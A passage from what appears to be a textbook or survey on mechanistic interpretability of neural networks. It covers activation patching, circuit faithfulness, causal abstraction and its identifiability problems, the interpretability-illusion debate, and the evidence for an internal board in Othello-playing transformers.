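Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the results can differ greatly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) ties the two directions to different claims. A component is sufficient to restore a behaviour if putting its clean activation into the corrupted run brings the behaviour back. It is necessary to maintain the behaviour if putting its corrupted activation into the clean run breaks it.

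A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. Suppose heads A and B both detect the word "after", and the model adds if either of them signals it. If a researcher corrupts only one head in the clean run, the other still signals "after" and the answer stays at 5:00, so neither head is necessary. But restoring either one in the corrupted run makes the model add, so each is sufficient. A researcher who only removed heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was involved in the task.

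Now suppose the model adds only if A and B both signal "after". Corrupting either head in the clean run breaks the answer, so each is necessary. Restoring just one head in the corrupted run doesn't change the answer, because the other still signals "before", so neither is sufficient. A researcher who only restored heads one at a time would miss both.

Removing heads in pairs would expose the redundancy in the first circuit, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, and testing them all would still miss redundant groups of three or more heads.

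A sufficient component may also be only the last step in a longer computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", because that activation already reflects what the head copied. The head is just as necessary, but this experiment would not reveal it.

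### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found redundancy of this kind in *Interpretability in the Wild*, one of the first detailed studies of a circuit in a language model. They examined how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes the signal from one component to another while leaving the first component's other routes unchanged.

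The circuit Wang and colleagues proposed has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this to reduce attention to "John", and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers kept these 26 heads and replaced the outputs of the others with average values, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's mean logit difference of 3.56.

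They then removed all the name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally contributed little to it, had taken over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later study by McGrath and colleagues in which such backups compensated for about 70% of a lost component's effect. An ablation can therefore make an important component look minor.

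To check whether the circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the resulting scores. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the scores should have matched. They did for randomly chosen heads and for whole groups, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the scores differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the intact model's entire score. A circuit can therefore reproduce most of a behaviour and still leave out parts of the model that can produce it.

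The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to choose "John" by mistake. An extra sentence about Mary raised the rate at which GPT-2 preferred "John" from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also left the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers, largely unexplained.

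### How the experimenter's choices affect the result

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Swapping "after" for "before" can locate where the model handles the operation, but it won't reveal heads that track the starting time, because they behave the same in both runs. To find those heads, the researcher has to change 2:00 to another time.

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of which names to corrupt affects the results even for a well-studied circuit. When they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, patching missed most of the name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause, almost every version of the method found all three.

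Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: replacing a key word with a similar one, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum", and adding random noise to the activations that represent the word. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Noise may disrupt the model in ways that no real prompt would. On ordinary sentences, the name movers gave the correct name 58% of their attention, but with noise they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacement where it is possible, although they don't claim that the results from noise are illusory.

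The choice of metric can make an experiment miss components that matter or pick out ones that don't. GPT-2 has "negative" heads that make the correct name less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave that name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and the probability metric missed one of the two negative heads. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such lower limit, revealed both.

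But the logit difference can give false positives, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. In the clock example, if a patch breaks the model so that it has no preference between "5:00" and "11:00", the logit difference rises from −2 to 0. The patch then scores 2/6, or 0.33, even though it restored no ability to add. Checking the two answers' logits separately would show that the logit for "11:00" had fallen and the logit for "5:00" had not risen.

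Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any ablation of a circuit:

- the size of the units, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to change a unit's whole output or a single connection
- the replacement value
- which tokens to change
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

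Seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of these choices. Miller and colleagues found that the choices strongly affected a circuit's faithfulness score, which measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. A figure like 87% therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit, and another reasonable test of the same circuit could give a quite different figure.

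### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Position*, the paper on causal claims about language models, Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, often called the ladder of causation. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher rung. Applied to a head that may handle "after" and "before", the rungs look like this:

| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What needs further evidence |
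|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the head's activation differ between "after" and "before" questions? | The operation is decodable from this head | The model uses this head to choose the operation |
| Intervention | Does changing the activation change the answers to a set of questions? | This change shifts the answers by a stated amount on these questions | This head is *the* mechanism, or matters for differently worded questions |
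| Counterfactual | The model answered this question with "5:00". Would it have said "11:00" if the activation had been different? | This change would have altered this answer | The same is true of other questions |

Probes provide evidence on the first rung, and ablation, patching and steering provide it on the second. For the third, Joshi and colleagues require the researcher to infer the background factors behind the original answer, hold them fixed, make the change, and work out what follows. They argue that ordinary patching only makes the change, because it doesn't include a model of what else to hold fixed.

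This requirement seems fairly easy to meet for a single activation in a language model. The weights and the prompt determine every activation, so rerunning the prompt with one altered value shows what the network would have computed. The requirement is much harder to meet for a more abstract claim, such as what the model would have said if it had taken the question to be about subtraction. Many different activations might count as taking it that way, and they might lead to different answers. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

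They also treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda use the word for the result of patching corrupted activations into clean runs. Researchers who report that a head is "necessary" should therefore state whether the claim is about an average over a set of prompts or about a single answer.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half were worded in a way that readers could take as stronger than the evidence behind them. Verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" caused many of these mismatches. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

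### Four tests of the same heads

A head may not carry an operation even if it is necessary, carries readable information about the task, and repairs the damage when a researcher puts it back. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) added a more demanding test. The study covered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. It ran the full version of the added test on roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

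To test whether five selected heads in Qwen were necessary for answering questions about clock times, researchers set the heads' output to zero. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.875 nats (natural-log units), which cut its probability to about 15% of what it had been. The largest fall on any other kind of question was 0.486 nats, so the damage was fairly specific to clock times.

In the decodability test, a simple probe used the selected heads to distinguish the kinds of question, with an accuracy between 76% and 93% across the three models. This is weak evidence that the selected heads are special, because randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question equally well or better.

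To test same-prompt repair, Quirke ablated the leading clock-time head and then restored its original activation. Restoring it only at the question tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when it was restored only at the answer tokens. The head evidently acts while the model is processing the question.

Quirke added a test of cross-prompt transfer, putting the head's activation from a question about adding time into a matched question about subtracting time. If the head carries the instruction to add, this patch should make the model tend to add. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, which more than triples its probability. But in a control where both questions asked for the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.338. A change of operation can't explain the rise in the control, so there is no reason to think it explains the smaller rise in the test. Other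 candidate answers also became more likely, including impossible ones, so the patch seems to have carried over general context from the first question.

Heads in other combinations failed in different ways:

| Model and question type | Damage repaired at question tokens | Change in log-probability of the transferred answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 | Control rose more (+1.338) |
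| Llama, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons | 1.04 | −0.015 | No effect |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 0.95 | +0.126 | Control moved about as much |

None of the heads that Quirke tested passed all four tests.

The toy circuits suggest one reason why a head could fail the transfer test and still help to carry the operation. Transfer tests whether the head is sufficient by itself, but the receiving question still contains the word "before", which many other heads are processing. If the model adds only when several components all signal addition, moving one of them will do nothing. Quirke also moved all five clock-time heads together, and the control still rose more (1.600 against 1.328), but moving a larger group might have had a different effect.

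Quirke ran two positive controls to check whether the method could detect a transferable operation. The first used a function vector, a direction averaged from a model's activations on worked examples of a task. Adding it to a prompt that didn't specify the task raised Qwen's success rate on comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800, so this kind of intervention can supply a missing instruction. But when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite comparison, the success rate stayed at zero. Clock-time questions also specify the operation, so they resemble the case in which the control failed.

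For the second control, Quirke trained a tiny transformer on one-digit addition and subtraction, with results that wrap round at ten. In one of three training runs, the network developed a compact internal state for the operation. Changing that state overrode the stated operation 94% of the time, versus 33% for the most effective random change of the same size. The other two networks learned the task perfectly without forming a strong state of this kind, so Quirke could not use them to test the method's sensitivity.

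Neither control shows that the method would detect a transferable operation in the attention heads of a full-sized model, so Quirke does not claim that none exists. Such an operation could be in the feed-forward layers, in a direction spread across a whole layer's activations, or in a larger combination of heads. The study also used only 25 questions of each kind, with fixed wording, and the main transfer results lack complete confidence intervals. Despite these limits, the study shows that a head can pass the tests of necessity, decodability and repair without passing the test of transfer.

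### Why a good predictor can be a poor control

A direction in a model's activations that predicts a behaviour well may have little effect when a researcher steers with it. Quirke gave Qwen problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$ and found a direction that clearly separated addition from subtraction. Adding that direction while the model wrote its answer should have made it use the other operation. This never happened in 32 attempts to switch from plus to minus or 32 attempts to switch from minus to plus, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 10.9% for each switch. Problems of the form $(a \pm b) + c$ gave the same result. The evidence is weaker for one of the two switches on the multiplication problems, because steering barely affected the output there. The experiment also had no positive control at the same layer.

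Prediction and steering depend on different things. A probe looks for a direction $w$ along which activations differ between the two operations. The effect of a small push $v$ on the model's output $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta y \approx g \cdot v$$

where $g$ describes how sensitive the output is to each number in the activation. The weights of the later layers largely determine $g$, and nothing in the fitting of a probe makes $w$ line up with it.

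In the extreme case, the best predictor has no effect whatsoever. Let $s$ be 1 for addition and −1 for subtraction, and let $n$ be a small number that depends on something irrelevant, such as the starting time. Suppose the activation consists of two numbers,

$$h_1 = s + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

and the later layers add if $h_1 + h_2$ is positive and subtract if it is negative. A probe that computes $h_1 - h_2$ recovers $s$ exactly, so no direction can predict the operation better. But steering along that direction raises $h_1$ and lowers $h_2$ by the same amount. Their sum never changes, and neither does the answer. Pushing both numbers up together would change it, although $h_1 + h_2$ is a noisier predictor because it equals $s + 2n$.

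In real models, there are other possible explanations too. The later layers may read the operation from a different token, or from a second copy that the researcher did not change. The model may also represent the operation with several directions, and the probe found only one of them.

Joshi and colleagues call a steering direction that reliably changes behaviour a control handle, and argue that its success alone does not show that the model represents the concept. The direction may mix several concepts, or work through a pathway that is inactive when the model answers ordinary questions. A steering direction for "after" would be stronger evidence that the model represents the concept if it also worked on differently worded questions and did not affect the starting time or the number of hours.

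## Can experiments single out one mechanism?

Patching one attention head tests one part of a model, but the claim that a network adds in columns, or that it detects repeated names, describes a whole procedure with intermediate steps. Researchers test such a claim by making matching changes to the procedure and to the network, then comparing their outputs. Agreement singles out the mechanism only if no other procedure could have passed the same test. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable when the evidence, together with the stated assumptions, rules out every other explanation.

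### Testing an algorithm against a network

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two to get an intermediate sum $S$, then adds the third. Given (1, 3, 5), this algorithm computes $S = 4$ and answers 9. Given (4, 5, 6), it computes $S = 9$ and answers 15. If a researcher reruns the algorithm on (1, 3, 5) but sets $S$ to 9, the value from the second run, it answers 9 + 5 = 14.

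The researcher then does the same to the network. If one hidden unit seems to play the role of $S$, they copy its activation from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5). This is called an interchange intervention. It is ordinary activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the exact output the network should give. A rival algorithm that adds the last two numbers first would have an intermediate sum of 11 on (4, 5, 6), so swapping that sum into the run on (1, 3, 5) should give 1 + 11 = 12. Both algorithms get every ordinary sum right, so correct answers alone cannot separate them, but an output of 14 after the swap would favour the first algorithm and 12 would favour the rival.

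An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if predictions like these hold for every permitted intervention. The definition requires a mapping $\tau$ that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. If $N_i$ is the network's state after an intervention $i$, and $A_{i'}$ is the algorithm's state after the matching intervention $i'$, then

$$\tau(N_i) = A_{i'}$$

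The researcher gets the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm.

In practice, researchers usually compare only the final answers, on a sample of swaps. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion that match:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

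If the network gives the predicted answer after 90 of 100 swaps, its IIA is 90%. The choice of swaps matters, because a unit that has no effect on the answer would pass the test on some swaps. For example, swapping $S$ between (1, 3, 5) and (2, 2, 6) should not change the answer, because 1 + 3 = 2 + 2.

$S$ might be in any of a vast number of places in a network, and it may be spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find directions in activation space along which swapping values produces the predicted answers. It reached an IIA of 100% on two tasks. But the search optimises the mapping to pass the test, so a pass is weaker evidence than it would be if the researcher had picked the location in advance.

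Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a related test called causal scrubbing. It uses only swaps that should not change the answer if the hypothesis is right. If a unit carries only $S$, then replacing its activation for (1, 3, 5) with its activation for (2, 2, 6) should leave the answer at 9.

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can disagree, as Erik Jenner and colleagues show in a comparison on the Alignment Forum. If the hypothesis is that every component matters and passes on everything it receives, causal scrubbing has no swaps to make, so it accepts this empty explanation, while interchange interventions can reject it. Causal scrubbing also compares average outputs, so a network that outputs 8 half the time and 10 the other half can pass when the right answer is 9. It is stricter in that it treats each route from input to output separately and can feed different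 inputs along each one. This may expose failures that ordinary swaps miss, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Neither test checks the intermediate steps directly, so both can accept an explanation with invented steps if those steps never affect the answer.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation that would pass, instead of stopping at the first. They trained a network on XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation.

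Researchers searched a tiny network for circuits and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then found, on average, about 536 valid ways to read each circuit as a set of logical operations, which makes roughly 45,000 combinations of circuit and reading.

A single neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if the researcher counts any activation above 0.3 as "true", and AND if the cut-off is 0.7. The neuron's activations alone give no reason to prefer either cut-off. The interpretations of different neurons must be consistent with each other, but many combinations are.

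Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 mappings between an algorithm and the network that passed the test perfectly, so the test did not establish which algorithm the network used or where the network implemented it.

Some of this variety is probably harmless. If a network has a spare neuron, a circuit that includes it and one that leaves it out can both pass, and few people would care which is right. XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for choosing between the candidates. A task with more inputs would constrain each neuron more, but a larger network would also provide more candidates. The ambiguity matters more when the explanations lead to different predictions that a researcher cares about, such as what the network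 will do if a particular neuron fails.

### Mappings that do the computation themselves

The mapping between network and algorithm can also be too flexible. Before swapping anything, researchers often transform the activations into a new set of numbers, then swap some of those and transform the result back. Most use a linear transformation, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on any network, provided that:

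- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- every layer gives different inputs different activations, so it keeps all the information about the input
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer
- the order of the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers
- the network solves the task

The result depends mostly on the second assumption, that an activation identifies the input. A powerful enough mapping can then recover that input and calculate the algorithm's output after the swap. The third assumption guarantees that some activation makes the network produce that output. The mapping has carried out the algorithm itself, much as a probe can add two digits and appear to have found a carry in the network.

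Sutter and colleagues tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice. They used Pythia language models and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm first works out whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then picks the name that should come next. The two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn this task, while those with 31 and 70 million don't. With a non-linear mapping, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. A network with random weights has not learned to complete these sentences, so the mapping must have supplied the ability. (This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.)

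The choice of mapping also changed conclusions about where a variable is located. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of items, linear mappings worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which suggested that the intermediate results were easiest to find early on. With non-linear mappings, the difference between layers disappeared.

Linear mappings seem more trustworthy. In the 410-million-parameter model, they reached near-perfect IIA only after full training, and their scores tracked the model's own progress. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. But the linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may have learned part of it.

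The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that one can be learned from limited data and applied to new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested the language model mappings on names absent from the mappings' training data, IIA was low, which is good evidence of memorisation.

### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

A linear mapping can mislead in a different way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace an activation only along a chosen direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, patching from run $A$ into run $B$ gives

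$$h' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the output is $2b$, so $a$ has no effect on it. The value of $a$ varies with the input, but $b$ is 0 for every input. Run $A$ has $a = 1, b = 0$, run $B$ has $a = 0, b = 0$, and both output 0. Patching from $A$ into $B$ along the direction (1, 1), rescaled to length 1, adds to $B$ the component of the difference between the runs that lies along this direction. The difference is (1, 0) and its component is (0.5, 0.5), so the patched activation is (0.5, 0.5) and the output rises from 0 to 1.

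Copying the whole activation from $A$ would have left the output at 0. The patch along (1, 1) works because $a$ differs between the runs and $b$ affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call $a$ causally disconnected and $b$ dormant.

Their own example adds a third number, which normally carries the signal. For an input $x$, the activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which is $x$. Patching along (1, 1, 0) from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 5. Patching the third number alone also gives an output of 5. Someone who looked only at outputs could not tell which patch had used the normal pathway.

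Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on the task about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find two directions. One was in the feed-forward part of layer 8, which the original circuit study had found to contribute very little. The other was in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. They then measured how much patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, where a reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

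| Patch | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward layer, the direction had a large effect even though replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of that effect. In the residual stream, the effect hardly depended on the disconnected part, which the researchers consider a success. They expect the problem to be common in feed-forward layers, because in GPT-2 small these compress 3,072 numbers into 768. At least three quarters of the dimensions are therefore disconnected, which leaves plenty of variation that a search can use.

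### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and treat such cases as facts about how networks represent things. They argue that the check in the last row of the table can rule out a good direction. In the three-number example, everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction and patched from 5 into 1, they calculated an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

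The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but that calculation doesn't rescale the remaining direction. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. The check still doesn't help in this example, because the direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 once its disconnected part is removed. Only one direction affects the output of such a simple network, so both directions reduce to it.

Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, on a task the model got right 91.6% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In an earlier study they saw IIA of around 85%. They also point out that the measure in the table can be misleading, since a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50% without changing the answer. In another experiment,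 on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues say that a learned direction, like any other learned model, needs many training examples and separate test examples.

Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. The low IIA shows that the direction poorly explains how GPT-2 chooses names, but it doesn't explain why patching that one direction had a sizeable effect when patching the whole layer didn't.

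The two-number example shows what the disagreement is about. Its output can also be written as

$$2b = (a + b) - (a - b)$$

For every real input, $b = 0$, so $a + b$ and $a - b$ are equal and their opposite effects cancel out. On this description, the network has two active signals and nothing is dormant, and the patch changes one signal without the other. Both descriptions are mathematically correct. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this for their toy network, but think it implausible that so many feed-forward layers in real models contain pairs of signals that happen to cancel.

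*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits the dispute by comparing learned patches with whole-activation patches at the same site. A learned patch never changes an activation by more than the natural difference between the two runs, so checking for unusually large activations won't reliably reveal a dormant pathway. The paper also notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). Patching the whole activation is an easy additional test, and a learned direction that has a much larger effect needs an explanation.

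### Three accounts of how networks multiply permutations

In one dispute, researchers disagreed about a mechanism despite having almost ideal conditions for finding it. The networks they studied have a single hidden layer and combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Given two of the 120 permutations of five objects, a network has to predict the result of performing one after the other, which mathematicians call a group operation. Researchers can test all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

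*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and finds the permutation that matches the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same set-up but concluded that a neuron tests for a fact such as "object 1 ends up in place 5". The neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to one that depends on the second, and the two cancel exactly when the fact is true of the combined permutation. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any permutation of five objects. The permutations that share such a fact form a coset.

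Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions on 128 networks. Removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. Reversing the sign of the numbers from one permutation reduced average accuracy to 0%, because the numbers from the two permutations no longer cancelled. Reversing the signs for both permutations left it at 100%. The networks also became more confident in the right answers when the researchers replaced the function that sets negative values to zero with one that makes them positive, a result predicted by the coset account but not the matrix account. Stander and colleagues found that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted cosets equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest.

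*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then showed that both groups had found real properties of the neurons but had not explained how the neurons combine. In the networks that Wu and colleagues could explain, the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors, and each neuron compares a pair of them. Neurons built this way have both of the properties found earlier.

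To test their explanation, they turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A better explanation lets the program prove a higher minimum, or prove it faster. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The coset account never gave a minimum above 0%. Their own explanation also gave 0% for about half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these lacked the proposed structure.

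They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions' success was therefore only weak support for the coset account, although failure could have counted strongly against it. A failed proof doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, because the method of turning the explanation into a proof may be too conservative.

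### What each response gives up

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Researchers could report every explanation that passes the tests and rely only on what those explanations share. This approach claims no more than the evidence supports, but researchers would have to stop claiming to know how the network works, and the explanations may have little in common. It also requires finding every explanation that passes, which Méloux and colleagues could do because their network was tiny.

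Another response is to restrict the mappings. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear ones when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. The result then depends on that assumption, and the method can miss variables encoded in other ways. The restriction also doesn't prevent every misleading result, since the patches Makelov and colleagues studied were linear.

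Testing on new inputs exposes mappings that have memorised their training examples, as it did with the unseen names, and rules out explanations fitted to a single case. It requires more data, and it can't distinguish between explanations that all generalise. For example, the XOR network has no untested inputs, and in the three-number example the patch along (1, 1, 0) gives the expected answer for every pair of inputs.

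The pragmatic option is to judge an explanation by how well it serves a purpose, such as predicting errors, changing behaviour or proving a minimum accuracy. Someone who does this can no longer claim to have found the one true mechanism, and an explanation that serves one purpose may fail at another. In the three-number example, patching along (1, 1, 0) lets an engineer control the output, but an engineer who wants a smaller network can delete the first two numbers and still get the right output for every input.

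## What does the evidence show about board tracking, belief tracking and introspection?

Researchers could test the permutation networks on every possible input, and they still disagreed about the mechanism. Nobody can test a language model that thoroughly, and the capacities that people attribute to language models are much broader. Three of them have at least some evidence of every kind: tracking the state of a game, tracking what someone else believes, and reporting on one's own internal states. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues rates how much research exists on each, for language models answering prompts on their own:

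| Capacity | Behavioural | Representational | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models, including game boards | Growing | Growing | Growing |
| Theory of mind, including belief tracking | Extensive | Sparse | Sparse |
| Self-knowledge, including introspection | Growing | Sparse | Sparse |

For agents studied in interaction, the textbook rates the behavioural evidence on board tracking, belief tracking and introspection as sparse and lists no representational or mechanistic evidence. A high rating means only that there is a lot of research, and the results may well conflict.

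### A network that learned Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. Anyone who sees only a list of moves has to work out which discs have changed colour to tell which moves are legal.

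Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained small transformers on such lists without giving them the rules or a board. One network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from championship games. On new games, the first network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

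Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, but non-linear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. Most of the computation of the board must have happened in the trained network rather than in the non-linear probe, because the same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained network, whose activations still carry some information about the moves.

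Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, worked out what the non-linear probes had been adding. The network doesn't encode a disc's colour directly. It encodes whether the disc belongs to the current player ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Let $m$ be 1 for mine and −1 for yours, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour is then

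$$c = m \times t$$

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only add up weighted copies of $m$ and $t$, and no weighted sum is high when they match and low when they differ. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached an accuracy of 99.6%, compared with about 75% for colours. The linear probes had failed at first because the researchers had picked the wrong variable.

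Both groups also edited the board. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board. If that board allowed eight moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. The average over 1,000 positions was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in 17 positions. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, which the network can't have been recalling from training, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

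Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. The average number of errors was 0.10 when they flipped a disc and 0.02 when they erased one, against about 2.7 without an edit. Adding a random direction would be very unlikely to produce the right set of moves so consistently. This is about the strongest evidence of use that can be had for any network, because particular moves could be predicted from the edits, not just some change in behaviour.

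### Shortcuts and narrow rules

The network's internal board does not explain everything the network does. If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the board should be complete at an earlier layer. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game the moves were sometimes complete first, and that this happened more often towards the end. Simpler rules may be enough late in a game, when most of the empty squares are legal moves. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

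Researchers who later traced individual neurons found that the network seems to work out the state of the board using many narrow rules. One neuron responds when a player has just taken square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule applies only to that part of the board, and it makes mistakes that later layers correct. These rules closely resemble the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues described for arithmetic.

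### Does the network treat the board consistently?

A network can encode a board and still treat the same position as two different ones when different moves lead to it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for this using only inputs and outputs. Their compression test takes two openings that lead to the same board and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two openings that lead to different boards and checks whether the network allows continuations that are legal on only one board after the matching opening but not the other.

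Checking that a program's next move is legal is not enough to show that it tracks the board. They illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

They applied the tests to the two Othello networks from Li and colleagues, and to networks that had learned turn-by-turn directions for journeys in Manhattan. They also introduced detours, with a 10% chance at each step of replacing the network's choice with the legal option to which it assigned the lowest probability.

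| Training data | Compression (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Valid games or routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1% |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |

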